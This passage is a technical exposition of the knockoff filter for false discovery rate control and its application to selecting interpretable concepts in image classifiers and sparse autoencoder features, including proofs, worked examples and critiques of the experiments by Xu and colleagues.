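and selects every variable with W_j ≥ τ. If no value of t passes, it selects nothing. Barber and Candès call this version knockoff+, because of the 1 added to the numerator. Xu and colleagues use the same rule for image concepts.

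Suppose an analyst has 39 concepts and sets q = 0.1. The table shows the counts at four thresholds.

| Threshold t | Concepts with W ≥ t | Concepts with W ≤ −t | Estimated false proportion | At most 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.091 | yes |
| 0.35 | 15 | 1 | 2/15 = 0.133 | no |
| 0.20 | 21 | 1 | 2/21 = 0.095 | yes |
| 0.10 | 24 | 5 | 6/24 = 0.250 | no |

Suppose also that every threshold below 0.20 fails. The rule takes the smallest threshold that passes, so τ = 0.20 and the filter selects 21 concepts. The failure at 0.35 does not change this result. One knockoff beat its original by more than 0.35, which pushed the estimate above the target, but the six additional positive statistics counted at 0.20 brought it back down.

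### Why the bound holds exactly

The filter picks its threshold after looking at the data, so it might stop where the estimated share of false discoveries is too low by chance. Barber and Candès proved that the actual share still stays below q on average.

Write V⁺(t) for the number of null concepts with W ≥ t and V⁻(t) for the number with W ≤ −t. The false proportion is V⁺(τ) divided by the number of selections. At the chosen threshold, the rule guarantees that 1 plus the number of large negative statistics is at most q times the number of selections. Since V⁻(τ) counts only some of those negative statistics,

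$$\text{false proportion} \le q \cdot \frac{V^+(\tau)}{1 + V^-(\tau)}$$

We still need to show that the fraction on the right averages at most 1. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (Luo, Fithian and Lei, 2022) presents the argument as a process in time. The threshold starts low enough to include every concept. As it rises, the concept with the smallest remaining magnitude drops out at each step, and the filter stops at the first threshold that passes.

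When an important concept drops out, the fraction stays the same. When a null concept drops out, its sign is equally likely to be any of the signs left among the null concepts. Suppose six positive and three negative ones remain, so the fraction is 6/(1 + 3) = 1.5. With probability 6/9 the next to leave is positive, and the fraction falls to 5/4 = 1.25. With probability 3/9 it is negative, and the fraction rises to 6/3 = 2. The average is

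$$\tfrac{6}{9} \times 1.25 + \tfrac{3}{9} \times 2 = 1.5$$

so on average the fraction doesn't move. Once no negative ones remain, it can only fall.

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. By the optional stopping theorem, if the decision to stop depends only on what has happened so far, the expected value at stopping is no higher than the starting value. The filter's rule meets this condition because it uses only the signs of the concepts that have dropped out and the numbers of positive and negative statistics that remain.

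At the start, V⁺ and V⁻ are the numbers of heads and tails in m₀ fair coin flips, where m₀ is the number of null concepts. With two null concepts, the fraction V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is 0 with probability 1/4, 1/2 with probability 1/2, and 2 with probability 1/4, so its average is 0.75. In general, the average is 1 − 2^(−m₀), which is below 1. The false discovery rate is therefore at most q for any sample size and any relationship between the outcome and the variables.

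This result depends on the added 1. Suppose the rule leaves it out and all concepts are null. In half of all runs, the statistic with the largest magnitude is positive. With the threshold set at that magnitude, the estimate is 0/1 = 0, which passes for any q, so the filter selects at least one concept. Since every selection is false, the false discovery rate is at least 50 percent.

Barber and Candès prove only that the rule without the 1 bounds a modified false discovery rate, which adds 1/q to the number of selections in the denominator. The modified rate is close to the ordinary one when many variables are selected. In a simulation where neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.9, both versions of the rule typically selected fewer than five variables, and the version without the 1 had a false discovery rate of 26.7 percent against a target of 20 percent.

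### At least 1/q selections, or none

The added 1 also sets a minimum length for the list. The numerator of the estimate is at least 1, so the estimate can be q or less only if the denominator, the number of selected concepts, is at least 1/q. At q = 0.1, the filter selects either no concepts or at least ten. Each large negative statistic raises this minimum by ten, to 20 with one and 30 with two. Three would require 40 selections, which is impossible with 39 concepts.

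| Target q | Smallest possible selection | With 39 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | possible |
| 0.1 | 10 | possible, with at most two large negative statistics |
| 0.05 | 20 | possible only if the 20 largest magnitudes all have positive signs |
| 0.02 | 50 | impossible |

Concept lists are often short. The arthritis model of Koh and colleagues has ten concepts, so at q = 0.1 the filter would select all ten or none. The skin lesion model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues has eight, so the filter would select none, because its lowest possible estimate of the false discovery share is 1/8, which is more than 0.1.

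The filter can have little power when only a few concepts matter, even if the list of candidates is long. Suppose five of the 39 concepts are important and q = 0.1. At this q, any nonempty list has at least ten concepts, so at least half of them are null. To keep the average false proportion at or below 10 percent, the filter must therefore return an empty list in at least 80 percent of runs. Its power cannot exceed 20 percent, no matter how strong the five effects are or how many images the analyst has. An empty list is thus weak evidence that no concept matters.

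The minimum exists because the filter reduces the evidence for each concept to a ranking and a sign. Barber and Candès show that the filter is equivalent to a test with "one-bit" p-values, 1/2 for a positive W and 1 for a negative one. A p-value of 1/2 is never convincing by itself, so the evidence has to come from a long run of mostly positive signs among the largest statistics.

Luo and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 200 simulated trials of five drugs each, in which ten of the 1,000 drugs were effective. At a target of 20 percent, the filter was much more powerful than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but it failed at 10 percent and below. They also applied the filter to real data on mutations that make HIV resistant to 16 drugs, mostly with 200 to 300 candidate mutations per drug. At a target of 5 percent, which requires 20 selections, the filter found almost nothing.

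When the knockoff filter returns an empty list, its actual false discovery rate is below the target. Calibrated knockoffs use up the difference by adding a second test for variables that the filter did not select. The method always selects everything that the ordinary filter does, with the same bound on the false discovery rate and under the same assumptions, but it takes more computation. On the HIV data, it made a fair number of discoveries at a target of 5 percent. It was developed mainly for the fixed-X filter but also has a model-X version.

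Unlike the filter, another approach for linear models uses p-values, which it calculates from the original variables and their knockoffs together. According to *Improving the adjusted Benjamini--Hochberg method using e-values in knockoff-assisted variable selection* (2026), this approach has more power than the filter when effects are weak and the target false discovery rate is low, and similar power otherwise.

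### Weak selections and repeated runs

The bound applies to the list as a whole, and the selections with the smallest W are the least reliable. A low error rate among the strong selections can offset a high one among the weak. Xiang, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null*, ran the filter on the HIV data for three drugs at a target of 20 percent and split each list into thirds by the size of W. When they checked the selected mutations against an independent dataset, the share that appeared to be false rose from the strongest third to the weakest.

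A proposed method estimates the risk that a single selection is false from the signs of statistics of similar size. If f is the density of all the statistics, then f(−w)/f(w) is an upper bound on the probability that a variable with W = w is null. In the example with 39 concepts, the 11 strongest selections have no negative counterparts of similar size and the other ten have one among them, so the rough estimates are 0 out of 11 and 1 out of 10. Counts this small provide little evidence, and the theory behind the method assumes a large number of variables.

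The list of selected concepts also depends on the random draw of the knockoffs. Two analysts with the same data and the same q can draw different knockoffs and select different concepts. Nobody has proved that the bound on the false discovery rate still holds if analysts try to reduce this variation by running the filter several times and keeping the concepts selected in most runs.

Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, solve this by giving each concept a score in each run. The score is zero if the run does not select the concept. Otherwise it is

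$$e_j = \frac{p}{1 + \#\{k : W_k \le -\tau\}}$$

In the example, each of the 21 selected concepts has a score of 39/2 = 19.5. The analyst averages the scores over many runs and finds the largest k for which k concepts have an average of at least p/(qk). Those k concepts form the final list.

For k = 21 and q = 0.1, the requirement is 39/2.1, or about 18.6, so with a single run the method selects the same 21 concepts as the filter. If ten runs each gave a score of 19.5 to the concepts they selected, a concept that only three runs selected would average 5.85 and drop out, because the requirement is never below 10 for 39 concepts. Ren and Barber prove that the final list keeps the bound for any number of runs. In their experiments, the method had similar power to a single run, and its results varied far less between repetitions.

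## How was the filter applied to image concepts, and what did it find?

The knockoff filter works on a table of variables, so applying it to images first requires a table of concept values. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept-based Explainable Model that Guarantees the False Discovery Rate*, produced one with a VAE, treated its latent variables as concepts, and selected among them with knockoffs. They found the selected concepts interpretable and could predict the class accurately from them alone. Their 2023 paper extends the method to concepts with human labels. It also adds a new way to train the concept extractor, because the filter selected most of the concepts on real labels.

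### From images to a list of concepts

The 2023 procedure takes a set of images with class labels and a target rate q, and has six steps:

1. Split the images into a learning part and a selection part.
2. Train the concept extractor φ on the learning part.
3. Run the trained extractor on every image in the selection part. For CelebA with gender as the class, this gives a table with one row per photograph and 39 columns.
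4. Make a knockoff of every column without using the labels.
5. Fit a lasso regression that predicts the label from all 78 columns, and compute W for each concept from the two coefficients.
6. Find the threshold τ for the chosen q and list every concept with W ≥ τ.

The split prevents one kind of false positive. If training uses the class labels, a large network can memorise the genders of the people in individual photographs and encode them in, say, its value for "oval face". That value would then predict gender in those photographs. Its knockoff, made without the labels, would predict gender less well, so the filter would probably select face shape. This can't happen in the selection part, because the extractor has never seen those labels and acts as a fixed function. The disadvantage is that each part has fewer images.

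The regression in step 5 is a new model used only for the test. It predicts the recorded label Y and is separate from the linear head that the classifier uses to make predictions.

### Two kinds of knockoffs

Xu and colleagues choose the method for making knockoffs according to how the concept values are distributed. For VAE latents they use second-order knockoffs, an approximation introduced by Candès and colleagues. The analyst estimates the means and covariances of the concepts and draws knockoffs as if the concepts were Gaussian. These knockoffs match the originals in means, variances and correlations, but not necessarily in other properties. Matching those three is enough when the variables are truly Gaussian. VAE training pushes the latents towards a standard Gaussian, so the approximation is reasonable.

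A concept bottleneck model learns to reproduce yes-or-no labels, so its concept values tend to cluster around two points. Suppose a concept is −1 or 1 with equal probability and is independent of the other concepts. Its second-order knockoff would be Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean and variance match, but a value of 0.3 could only come from the knockoff. Because the two columns can be told apart, a null concept is no longer guaranteed to beat its knockoff exactly as often as it loses.

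For CBM concepts, Xu and colleagues therefore use a method by Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018), in *Deep Knockoffs*. A neural network takes a row of concept values and a row of random noise, and outputs a row of knockoffs. Training minimises

$$J = \gamma J_{\text{MMD}} + \lambda J_{\text{second-order}} + \delta J_{\text{decorrelation}}$$

where γ, λ and δ are weights that the analyst chooses.

J_MMD measures how much swapping originals and knockoffs changes their joint distribution. At each training step, the method divides the rows into two halves and makes knockoffs for both. It leaves one half unchanged and swaps originals with knockoffs in the other, once for all concepts and once for a random subset of them. It then compares the two halves using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much more rows from the same half resemble each other than rows from different halves do. Romano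 and colleagues prove that the expected value of J_MMD is zero if the knockoffs are exact and positive otherwise.

J_second-order penalises differences in means and covariances. In principle J_MMD also penalises them, but Romano and colleagues found that the extra term often shortened training. J_decorrelation penalises similarity between a concept and its own knockoff. Without it, the network could copy its input, and the filter would have no power.

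Training on a finite dataset gives only approximate knockoffs. Romano and colleagues prove a weak form of convergence, in which the gradients become small on average, and suggest several checks on the finished network. One is to collect rows with and without a swap and find each row's nearest neighbour. If the knockoffs are exact, the neighbour belongs to the same group as the row about half of the time. A higher share means that the swap has changed the distribution.

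To make this training easier, Xu and colleagues first pass every CBM concept value through the hyperbolic tangent, which maps all numbers to between −1 and 1. The function preserves the order of the values but shrinks the differences between large ones. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.46, while 3 and 6 become 0.995 and 0.99999. A photograph with a fairly high score for "eyeglasses" therefore enters the regression with almost the same value as one with an extremely high score.

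### The guarantee in Theorem 2

To state a bound on the false discovery rate, Xu and colleagues have to define which concepts are null. In their Theorem 2 they use the coefficients

$$\beta_\phi = C^{-1} r, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[z z^\top], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}[z Y]$$

where z is the vector of concept values that the trained extractor gives for an image, and Y is the image's label. Concept j is null if the j-th entry of β_φ is zero. The theorem states that the procedure's list has a false discovery rate of at most q, whatever method the analyst used to train the extractor. It requires model-X knockoffs and a positive definite matrix C, which means that no concept is an exact weighted sum of the others.

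These are the coefficients that an ordinary least-squares regression without an intercept would give with unlimited images. The vector r measures how each concept varies with the label, and the inverse of C corrects for correlations among the concepts. Suppose there are only two concepts, "beard" and "necktie", with a correlation of 0.6. Their correlations with the label "male" are 0.5 and 0.3, and all three variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Then

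$$\beta_\phi = \frac{1}{1-0.6^2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.6\\ -0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

"Necktie" is null because its correlation with "beard" fully explains its correlation with the label (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). Xu and colleagues describe a null concept as one with neither a direct nor an indirect effect on the label. This example contradicts that description, since "necktie" is indirectly associated with the label but still gets a coefficient of zero.

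If neckties had a correlation of 0.35 with the label instead, their coefficient would be 0.08 and "necktie" would count as important. The definition sets no minimum size for the coefficient, so a concept with a coefficient of 0.0001 would also count as important.

The formula treats the label as a number, which suits gender because an analyst can code it as 0 and 1. With ten digit classes, the coefficients depend on how the analyst codes them as numbers. A zero coefficient is also not quite equivalent to conditional independence, the condition for which Candès and colleagues proved their bound.

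### A test with known answers

Nobody knows which concepts are truly null for the genders recorded in CelebA, so the false discovery rate cannot be measured there. Xu and colleagues therefore created artificial labels. They trained extractors on CelebA's 202,599 photographs, some with the 40 attribute annotations and some without, and took a random sample of m rows of concept values. For each row z they computed the label

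$$y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \beta^\top z + \varepsilon > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The vector β has k non-zero entries in random positions, each equal to a/√m or −a/√m. These k concepts are important by construction, and all others are null. The number a sets the strength of the effects. Dividing by √m keeps the task about equally hard for any sample size, because the random error of a regression coefficient also shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With a = 5 and 10,000 rows, each important concept would have a coefficient of 0.05 or −0.05.

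Xu and colleagues set a target false discovery rate of 10 percent (q = 0.1) and averaged the results of ten trials. The knockoff filter kept the rate below this target for both VAE and CBM concepts, and its power grew as a increased. The lasso mostly exceeded the target, but the comparison somewhat favours the filter because the lasso isn't designed to control the false discovery rate at a particular level.

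The result is most informative for CBM concepts because their knockoffs came from a trained network and were only approximate, so the theorem alone could not guarantee that the bound would hold. But ten trials give only a rough estimate. If the false proportion varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average would have a standard error of about 0.03.

The test also covers only the statistical part of the procedure. Xu and colleagues computed the labels from the extractor's own concept values, so the result did not depend on whether the value for "beard" actually measured beards. The labels followed a linear rule with many coefficients set to exactly zero, and real labels may not follow such a rule.

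### Why the filter selected over 80 percent of the concepts

On real labels, the filter selected more than 80 percent of the concepts from an ordinary VAE or CBM. For gender in CelebA, this means more than 31 of the 39. An explanation that long is hardly more useful than the full list of candidates.

The filter could return such a long list without exceeding its error rate, because under Theorem 2 a concept is null only if its coefficient is exactly zero. Xu and colleagues point out that all concepts learned from data depend on the label to some degree. In CelebA, many of the annotated attributes depend on the "Male" label. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, calculated correlations with "Male" of −0.79 for lipstick, −0.67 for heavy makeup and 0.33 for neckties. According to *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal activations,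 men account for at least 99.9 percent of the training photographs labelled with a moustache, goatee or sideburns, and 88 percent of those labelled with a double chin.

Even a facial expression can be linked to gender. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) describes a search of CelebA photographs for "smiling" in which the top 50 results showed only women.

A concept can correlate with the label and still have a coefficient of zero, as "necktie" does in the example above, but only if the other concepts account for its correlation perfectly. That would be a coincidence in real photographs.

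A large dataset makes it easier to detect small coefficients. For a concept with variance 1, the random error of its coefficient is very roughly 1/√n with n images, so about 0.01 with 10,000 images and 0.003 with 100,000. A coefficient of 0.02 might be too small to matter, but it is about six times the random error in the larger dataset. Adding images therefore tends to lengthen the list of selected concepts.

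Xu and colleagues call the unwanted selections false positives, meaning concepts that a person considers irrelevant, whatever their coefficients. In the test with artificial labels, a false positive was a concept with a coefficient of zero, and the bound on the false discovery rate applies only to false positives of that kind.

### Training the extractor to use fewer concepts

Xu and colleagues kept the test as it was and changed the concepts. Concept sparsity regularization (CSR) trains the extractor together with a linear head and penalises the head for relying on many concepts. The training objective is

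$$\min_{\phi,\,\beta}\;\; \alpha_1 L_R + \alpha_2 L_D + \alpha_3 L_C + \alpha_4 L_Y + \alpha_5 \lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

where β now stands for the head's coefficients. Setting some of the weights α to zero gives several familiar models as special cases.

| Term | What it penalises | VAE | CSR-VAE | CBM | CSR-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_R | differences between the image and its reconstruction | yes | yes | no | no |
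| L_D | departure of the latents from a standard Gaussian | yes | yes | no | no |
| L_C | errors in predicting the labelled concepts | no | no | yes | yes |
| L_Y | errors in predicting the class | no | yes | optional | yes |
| ‖β‖₁ | the sum of the absolute coefficients of the head | no | yes | no | yes |

The last term penalizes every nonzero coefficient, so if a concept barely helps to predict the class, training pushes its coefficient towards zero. The class error then has little influence on how the extractor computes that concept, and information about the class becomes concentrated in the concepts that the head still uses. When the filter later fits its own regression, the other concepts contribute less to the prediction.

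The penalty works properly only in combination with the other terms. If the extractor doubled all its concept values and the head halved all its coefficients, the predictions would stay the same and the penalty would halve, without any concept becoming less important. L_D prevents this in a VAE by keeping the latents close to variance 1. In a CBM, L_C has a similar effect by tying the values to human labels.

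Xu and colleagues originally formulated CSR as a two-level problem, which involves finding the head with the lowest class error for each candidate extractor and then penalising the size of that head's coefficients. This is slow because each change to the extractor requires finding a new head. Training the extractor and head together is faster, and they state that it becomes equivalent to the original problem as α₄ grows without limit.

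The equivalence between the original problem and joint training is doubtful. In the original problem, class error determines only the head, so an extractor could avoid the penalty if its concepts were useless for prediction. In joint training, class error also trains the extractor, which makes the concepts more predictive.

In the experiments on real labels, Xu and colleagues set α₄, the weight on class error, to 100 times α₅, the weight on the sparsity penalty on the coefficients. As they raised α₅, and α₄ with it, the filter selected a smaller share of the concepts and the linear head became more accurate. They attribute the gain in accuracy to the heavier weight on class error. Because both weights changed together, the experiments do not show how much of the drop in selected concepts is due to the sparsity penalty.

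For CSR-VAE, a head using only the selected concepts was as accurate as one using all of them. With an ordinary VAE, restricting the head to the selected concepts lowered accuracy. For CSR-CBM, an accuracy gap between the two heads appeared as α₅ increased. Xu and colleagues explain that each concept in a CBM must keep its assigned meaning, so too much sparsity lowers the filter's power and removes concepts the head needs.

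Keeping these meanings also limits what CSR can do to an individual concept. If the extractor reproduces the human annotations for "young" faithfully, its values will correlate with gender as strongly as the annotations do. For the coefficient of "young" in β_φ to approach zero, either the other concept values must come to supply the same information or the extractor must measure "young" less faithfully.

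Theorem 2 holds for any extractor, so it covers CSR models, but its bound then applies to the concepts of the new model. CSR does not remove errors from the explanation of the old one. Suppose a company uses a gender classifier and finds that the filter selects 33 of its 39 concepts. Retraining with CSR might give a second classifier with 15 selected concepts. The company could switch to the second classifier, but it would learn nothing new about the first from the shorter list.

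CSR made no significant difference in the experiment with artificial labels. Xu and colleagues had expected this, because the rule that produced those labels was already sparse.

### Shape, width, colour and brightness of digits

Xu and colleagues used Colored MNIST to test the method on concepts without human labels. They added six colours to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used the digit as the class. A person would expect a digit's shape to matter for recognising it, but not its colour.

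To check the selected latents, they trained a separate classifier, ω, to recognise the digits. They then changed one latent variable at a time to values between −3 and 3 and used the decoder to produce the corresponding images. They defined a latent's change rate as the share of these images that ω assigned to a different class from the original image.

Over ten runs, the filter tended to select the latents with higher change rates, for both the ordinary VAE and CSR-VAE. This supports the selections with evidence from outside the regression. But the change rate is a limited measure of importance, because it describes how ω responds to decoded images, while the filter tests how the latents relate to the recorded digit. It also has no natural cut-off above which a latent counts as important, so it can't be used to count false positives.

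The two models' change rates are also hard to compare. CSR-VAE's rates were lower overall, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its latents being distributed differently. Setting a latent to 3 may alter the digit in one model and barely change it in the other.

The researchers picked four latents from each model according to what visibly changed in the decoded images. They judged shape and width important, and colour and brightness unimportant. With the ordinary VAE, the filter selected all four. With CSR-VAE (α₂ = 5, α₅ = 32), it selected shape and width but not colour or brightness.

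This is the paper's clearest example of CSR removing unwanted concepts, but it rests on a few hand-picked latents. It also does not explain why the filter selected colour. If the colours were independent of the digits, a latent that encoded only colour would be null, and the filter should rarely select it. Its selection could be one of the errors allowed by a false discovery rate of 10 percent, or a sign that the knockoffs were too inaccurate.

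The latent may also have carried information about shape that was too slight to notice in the images. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues report that the filter sometimes treated two latents differently even though they appeared to have about the same meaning.

CSR-VAE also predicted the digits more accurately than the ordinary VAE and β-VAE, a variant that puts more weight on the Gaussian term. This is unsurprising, since of the three, only CSR-VAE uses the digit labels to train its extractor.

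### Beards, earrings, youth and blond hair

In the experiment on gender in CelebA, Xu and colleagues ran the procedure ten times for the ordinary CBM and for each of several values of α₅ in CSR-CBM, and recorded how often the filter selected each concept. The concepts it selected most often included ones that they considered important for human vision, such as "no beard" and "wearing earrings". But it also frequently selected "young" and "blond hair", which they considered unimportant.

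They suggest that the model and people may rely on different features, so a concept that seems irrelevant to a person could still matter to the model. A simpler explanation is that blond hair is much more common in the photographs of women than in those of men. *ExMap* (2024), a study of classifiers that rely on misleading correlations, reports that CelebA's 162,770 training images include 22,880 photographs of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. That is 24 percent of the photographs of women and 2 percent of those of men.

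The difference is so well known that researchers use it to test image classifiers. In *HSFM*, for example, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) train networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA and try to stop them from relying on gender.

"Young" is also informative. According to *SwordBench*, annotators labelled 63 percent of the men in the training set as young, compared with 78 percent of all people, which implies about 88 percent of the women. These counts give both "young" and "blond hair" a correlation of about −0.3 with "male". This is nearly as strong as the correlation for neckties, a concept few people would call irrelevant.

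Park and He also clustered 39 attributes by correlation. "No Beard", "Wearing Earrings", "Young" and "Blond Hair" were all in one cluster, with lipstick and heavy makeup. "Male" was in another, with moustaches, neckties and grey hair. The correlations therefore do not separate the two concepts that Xu and colleagues considered important from the two they considered unimportant.

The filter tests whether a concept adds information to the others, which is a stricter requirement than correlation with the label. A rough calculation with two concepts suggests that "young" can meet it. Park and He found a correlation of 0.25 between "Young" and "Wearing Lipstick". Putting this into the formula of Theorem 2, with all variables scaled to variance 1, gives

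$$\beta_{\text{young}} = \frac{-0.30 - 0.25 \times (-0.79)}{1 - 0.25^2} \approx -0.11$$

The coefficient of lipstick is about −0.76. Lipstick is by far the better predictor, but the coefficient of "young" would still be easy to detect in a large dataset. Including the other 37 concepts could reduce it further, and the calculation uses human annotations rather than the extractor's values. Still, "young" and "blond hair" may well be correct selections in the sense of Theorem 2. The label comes from photographs of celebrities, so a selection can be correct here even if it looks wrong for people in general. Park and He add that "Male" records how someone classified a person's appearance, which may not match the person's gender identity.

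As α₅ increased, the selection rate of every concept fell. Xu and colleagues regard this as effective suppression of false positives. But selecting every concept less often also means missing important ones, and the growing gap in accuracy suggests that this happened. Because it isn't known which concepts are truly important, the selection rates alone cannot show whether the unimportant concepts disappeared faster than the important ones.

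Low selection rates are also ambiguous. At a target of q = 0.1, the filter selects either nothing or at least ten of the 39 concepts (26 percent). If the average selection rate at that target is below 26 percent, the filter must have selected nothing in some runs, so a concept with a selection rate of 20 percent might have been selected in every run where the filter selected anything.

### The same recipe for a language model

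Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied nearly the same procedure to text. Enkhbayar called it the first use of knockoffs in interpretability, but Xu and colleagues had already used them on image concepts. The candidates were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. The activations came from Pythia-70M, a small language model, as it processed 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled as positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768 in one layer and made Gaussian knockoffs for them. At q = 0.1, the filter selected 129 of the 512.

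This is 25 percent of the candidates, far below the share the filter selected from ordinary VAEs and CBMs. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 percent are noise or spurious correlations. But a feature can miss the threshold because its effect is too weak to detect, and a regression with 1,024 columns and 4,096 sentences has limited power.

The statistic W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for the other 180. With valid knockoffs, W is positive as often as negative for null features, so on average they would account for at most about 180 of the positive values. This leaves about 150 or more features that carry information about the label, compared with the 129 on the list.

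Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values of W as signs of misleading features. But null features get negative values by chance, and the filter relies on this to estimate its errors.

The Gaussian knockoffs are a bigger weakness here than in the experiments with VAEs. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active for only 5 percent of the inputs and zero for the rest. A Gaussian variable is almost never exactly zero, so a glance at the two columns would distinguish such a feature from its knockoff.

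## When does the error guarantee fail?

The filter's guarantee holds only for valid knockoffs, and making them requires the joint distribution of the concepts. Nobody knows this distribution for values that a neural network computes from photographs, so the analyst has to estimate it. (Some assumption about the concepts is unavoidable, because no test of conditional independence is both valid and useful for every possible distribution.)

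Poor knockoffs can cause the method to select too many null concepts, which breaks the guarantee. They can also cause it to miss important concepts, which lowers power but does not break the guarantee.

### Estimating how the concepts vary together

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, worked out how far an estimation error can raise the false discovery rate. Write P_j for the true distribution of concept j given the other concepts, and Q_j for the distribution that the analyst assumed when making the knockoffs. The error for concept j is

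$$\widehat{\text{KL}}_j = \sum_i \log \frac{P_j(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,-j})\; Q_j(\tilde x_{ij} \mid x_{i,-j})}{Q_j(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,-j})\; P_j(\tilde x_{ij} \mid x_{i,-j})}$$

where i runs over the images. The sum measures how much more probable the observed columns are than the same columns with original and knockoff exchanged. If Q_j equals P_j, every fraction is 1 and the sum is 0. A large value means that someone who knew both distributions could tell which column was the original. The average of this quantity is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

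The bound for the filter is

$$\text{FDR} \le \min_{\varepsilon \ge 0}\left\{ q\, e^{\varepsilon} + \Pr\left(\max_{j \in H_0} \widehat{\text{KL}}_j > \varepsilon\right) \right\}$$

The first term is the target rate, raised by a factor that depends on the tolerated divergence ε. The second is the probability that at least one null concept has a divergence above ε. If that probability is 5 percent at ε = 0.2, then for a target of 10 percent the bound is 12.2 + 5, or about 17 percent.

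Barber and colleagues also prove that no bound that holds for every selection method can be much better. If a concept's divergence is almost certain to be at least ε, there is a rule for the labels and a selection method for which the FDR is exactly q when Q_j is correct, but at least q(2 − e^(−ε)) when P_j is correct. That method is a hypothesis test built for the proof, not the knockoff filter. The table compares the two results for q = 0.1.

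| Divergence ε | First term of the upper bound | FDR that some method reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.163 |

The divergence is a sum over images, so tiny errors add up. Suppose the logarithm of the fraction above never exceeds 0.001 for any image, so the assumed likelihood ratios are off by at most about 0.1 percent. With 39 concepts and 10,000 images, a lemma in the same paper implies that all the divergences are below 0.39 with a probability of at least 38/39. The bound on the FDR is then about 17 percent. If the errors are ten times larger, the limit on the divergences rises to 4.3 and the bound on the FDR exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the FDR.

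For a fixed error in Q_j, adding labelled images makes the bound worse, because a small mismatch becomes easier to detect. Unlabelled images help, since the analyst can use them to estimate Q_j. For Gaussian concepts, Barber and colleagues show that it is enough to have many more than n · d · log²(p) unlabelled rows, where n is the number of labelled rows, p the number of concepts, and d the largest number of non-zero entries in any column of the inverse covariance matrix. With n = 10,000, p = 39 and d = 5, that product is about 670,000, more than three times the roughly 200,000 photographs in CelebA.

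These figures are pessimistic because the bound covers every possible knockoff statistic, including one designed to detect differences between originals and knockoffs. A lasso coefficient is only a coarse summary of a column and may not reflect most of those differences. Barber and colleagues therefore expect lower rates in practice, and leave tighter bounds for particular statistics to future work.

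If the knockoff of a single concept is badly wrong, that concept can add at most one more false selection. The term q·e^ε still bounds the expected share of selections that are null concepts with a divergence of at most ε.

### When matching means and covariances is not enough

Second-order knockoffs suit Gaussian latents, but other concepts can differ from their knockoffs in ways that means and covariances do not capture.

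The simplest case is a concept whose values are bounded between −1 and 1. If the values are all close to −1 or 1, their variance is close to 1, and about 32 percent of a Gaussian knockoff's values fall outside that range. The true distribution P_j gives such values zero probability. The theorem of Barber and colleagues assumes that P_j and Q_j allow the same values, so it gives no guarantee here.

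When concepts are sparse, a visible difference between the concept and knockoff columns can easily cause false selections, though it does not always do so. Suppose two concepts are both zero in 90 percent of images. In the other 10 percent, each has a value of √10 or −√10, and their signs are independent. Each concept has variance 1 and their correlation is zero, so their second-order knockoffs are independent Gaussian noise. If the outcome y equals the first concept, the second one is null.

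Suppose a column's importance is the absolute value of the sum of its values, each multiplied by the outcome. For the null concept, each active image adds +10 or −10 to the sum, which gives a variance of 10 per image. For its knockoff, the variance is only 1 per image. Both sums are zero on average, but the null concept's sum is typically about three times as large in absolute value. In a large dataset, the null concept therefore has a higher importance than its knockoff about 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

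The filter estimates the number of false selections from the number of negative statistics. If many null concepts behaved like this one, the estimate would be at most about a quarter of the true number.

Romano and colleagues found such failures with second-order knockoffs, which exceeded a 10 percent target in two simulations with 100 variables, 30 of which had real effects. In one simulation, 30 randomly chosen variables in each row shared the same random value, and the other 70 were zero. In the other, the variables had a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian does.

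They stayed within it in two other simulations with non-Gaussian variables, one using genetic variants coded as 0, 1 or 2 and the other a mixture of three Gaussian distributions. Ren and Barber also use second-order knockoffs for binary data on HIV mutations, and cite experience that the approximation often affects power without raising the FDR. The proof doesn't cover binary concepts, but the error rate may still be acceptable for them.

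*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) stresses that originals and knockoffs must also be exchangeable as one joint vector. Drawing each knockoff from the correct distribution given the other concepts does not ensure this. Suppose "beard" and "necktie" have a correlation of 0.6, and the analyst independently draws a copy of each from its distribution given the other. The two copies have a correlation of only 0.6³, or about 0.22, so it would be easy to notice if both concepts were swapped with their copies.

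### How deep knockoffs help, and how to check them

Deep knockoffs address this problem by including the maximum mean discrepancy in their training objective. This measure uses Gaussian kernels, which makes it sensitive to all moments of the distribution, not just the first two. Deep knockoffs kept the FDR within the target in the two simulations where second-order knockoffs failed. For the sparse variables, they were still visibly inexact, though closer to exchangeable than second-order knockoffs.

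The training needs some care. Romano and colleagues trained each network on 10,000 rows. For the heavy-tailed variables, they cut the weight on matching covariances to a hundredth of the weight on the maximum mean discrepancy, because a few extreme values can distort an estimated covariance.

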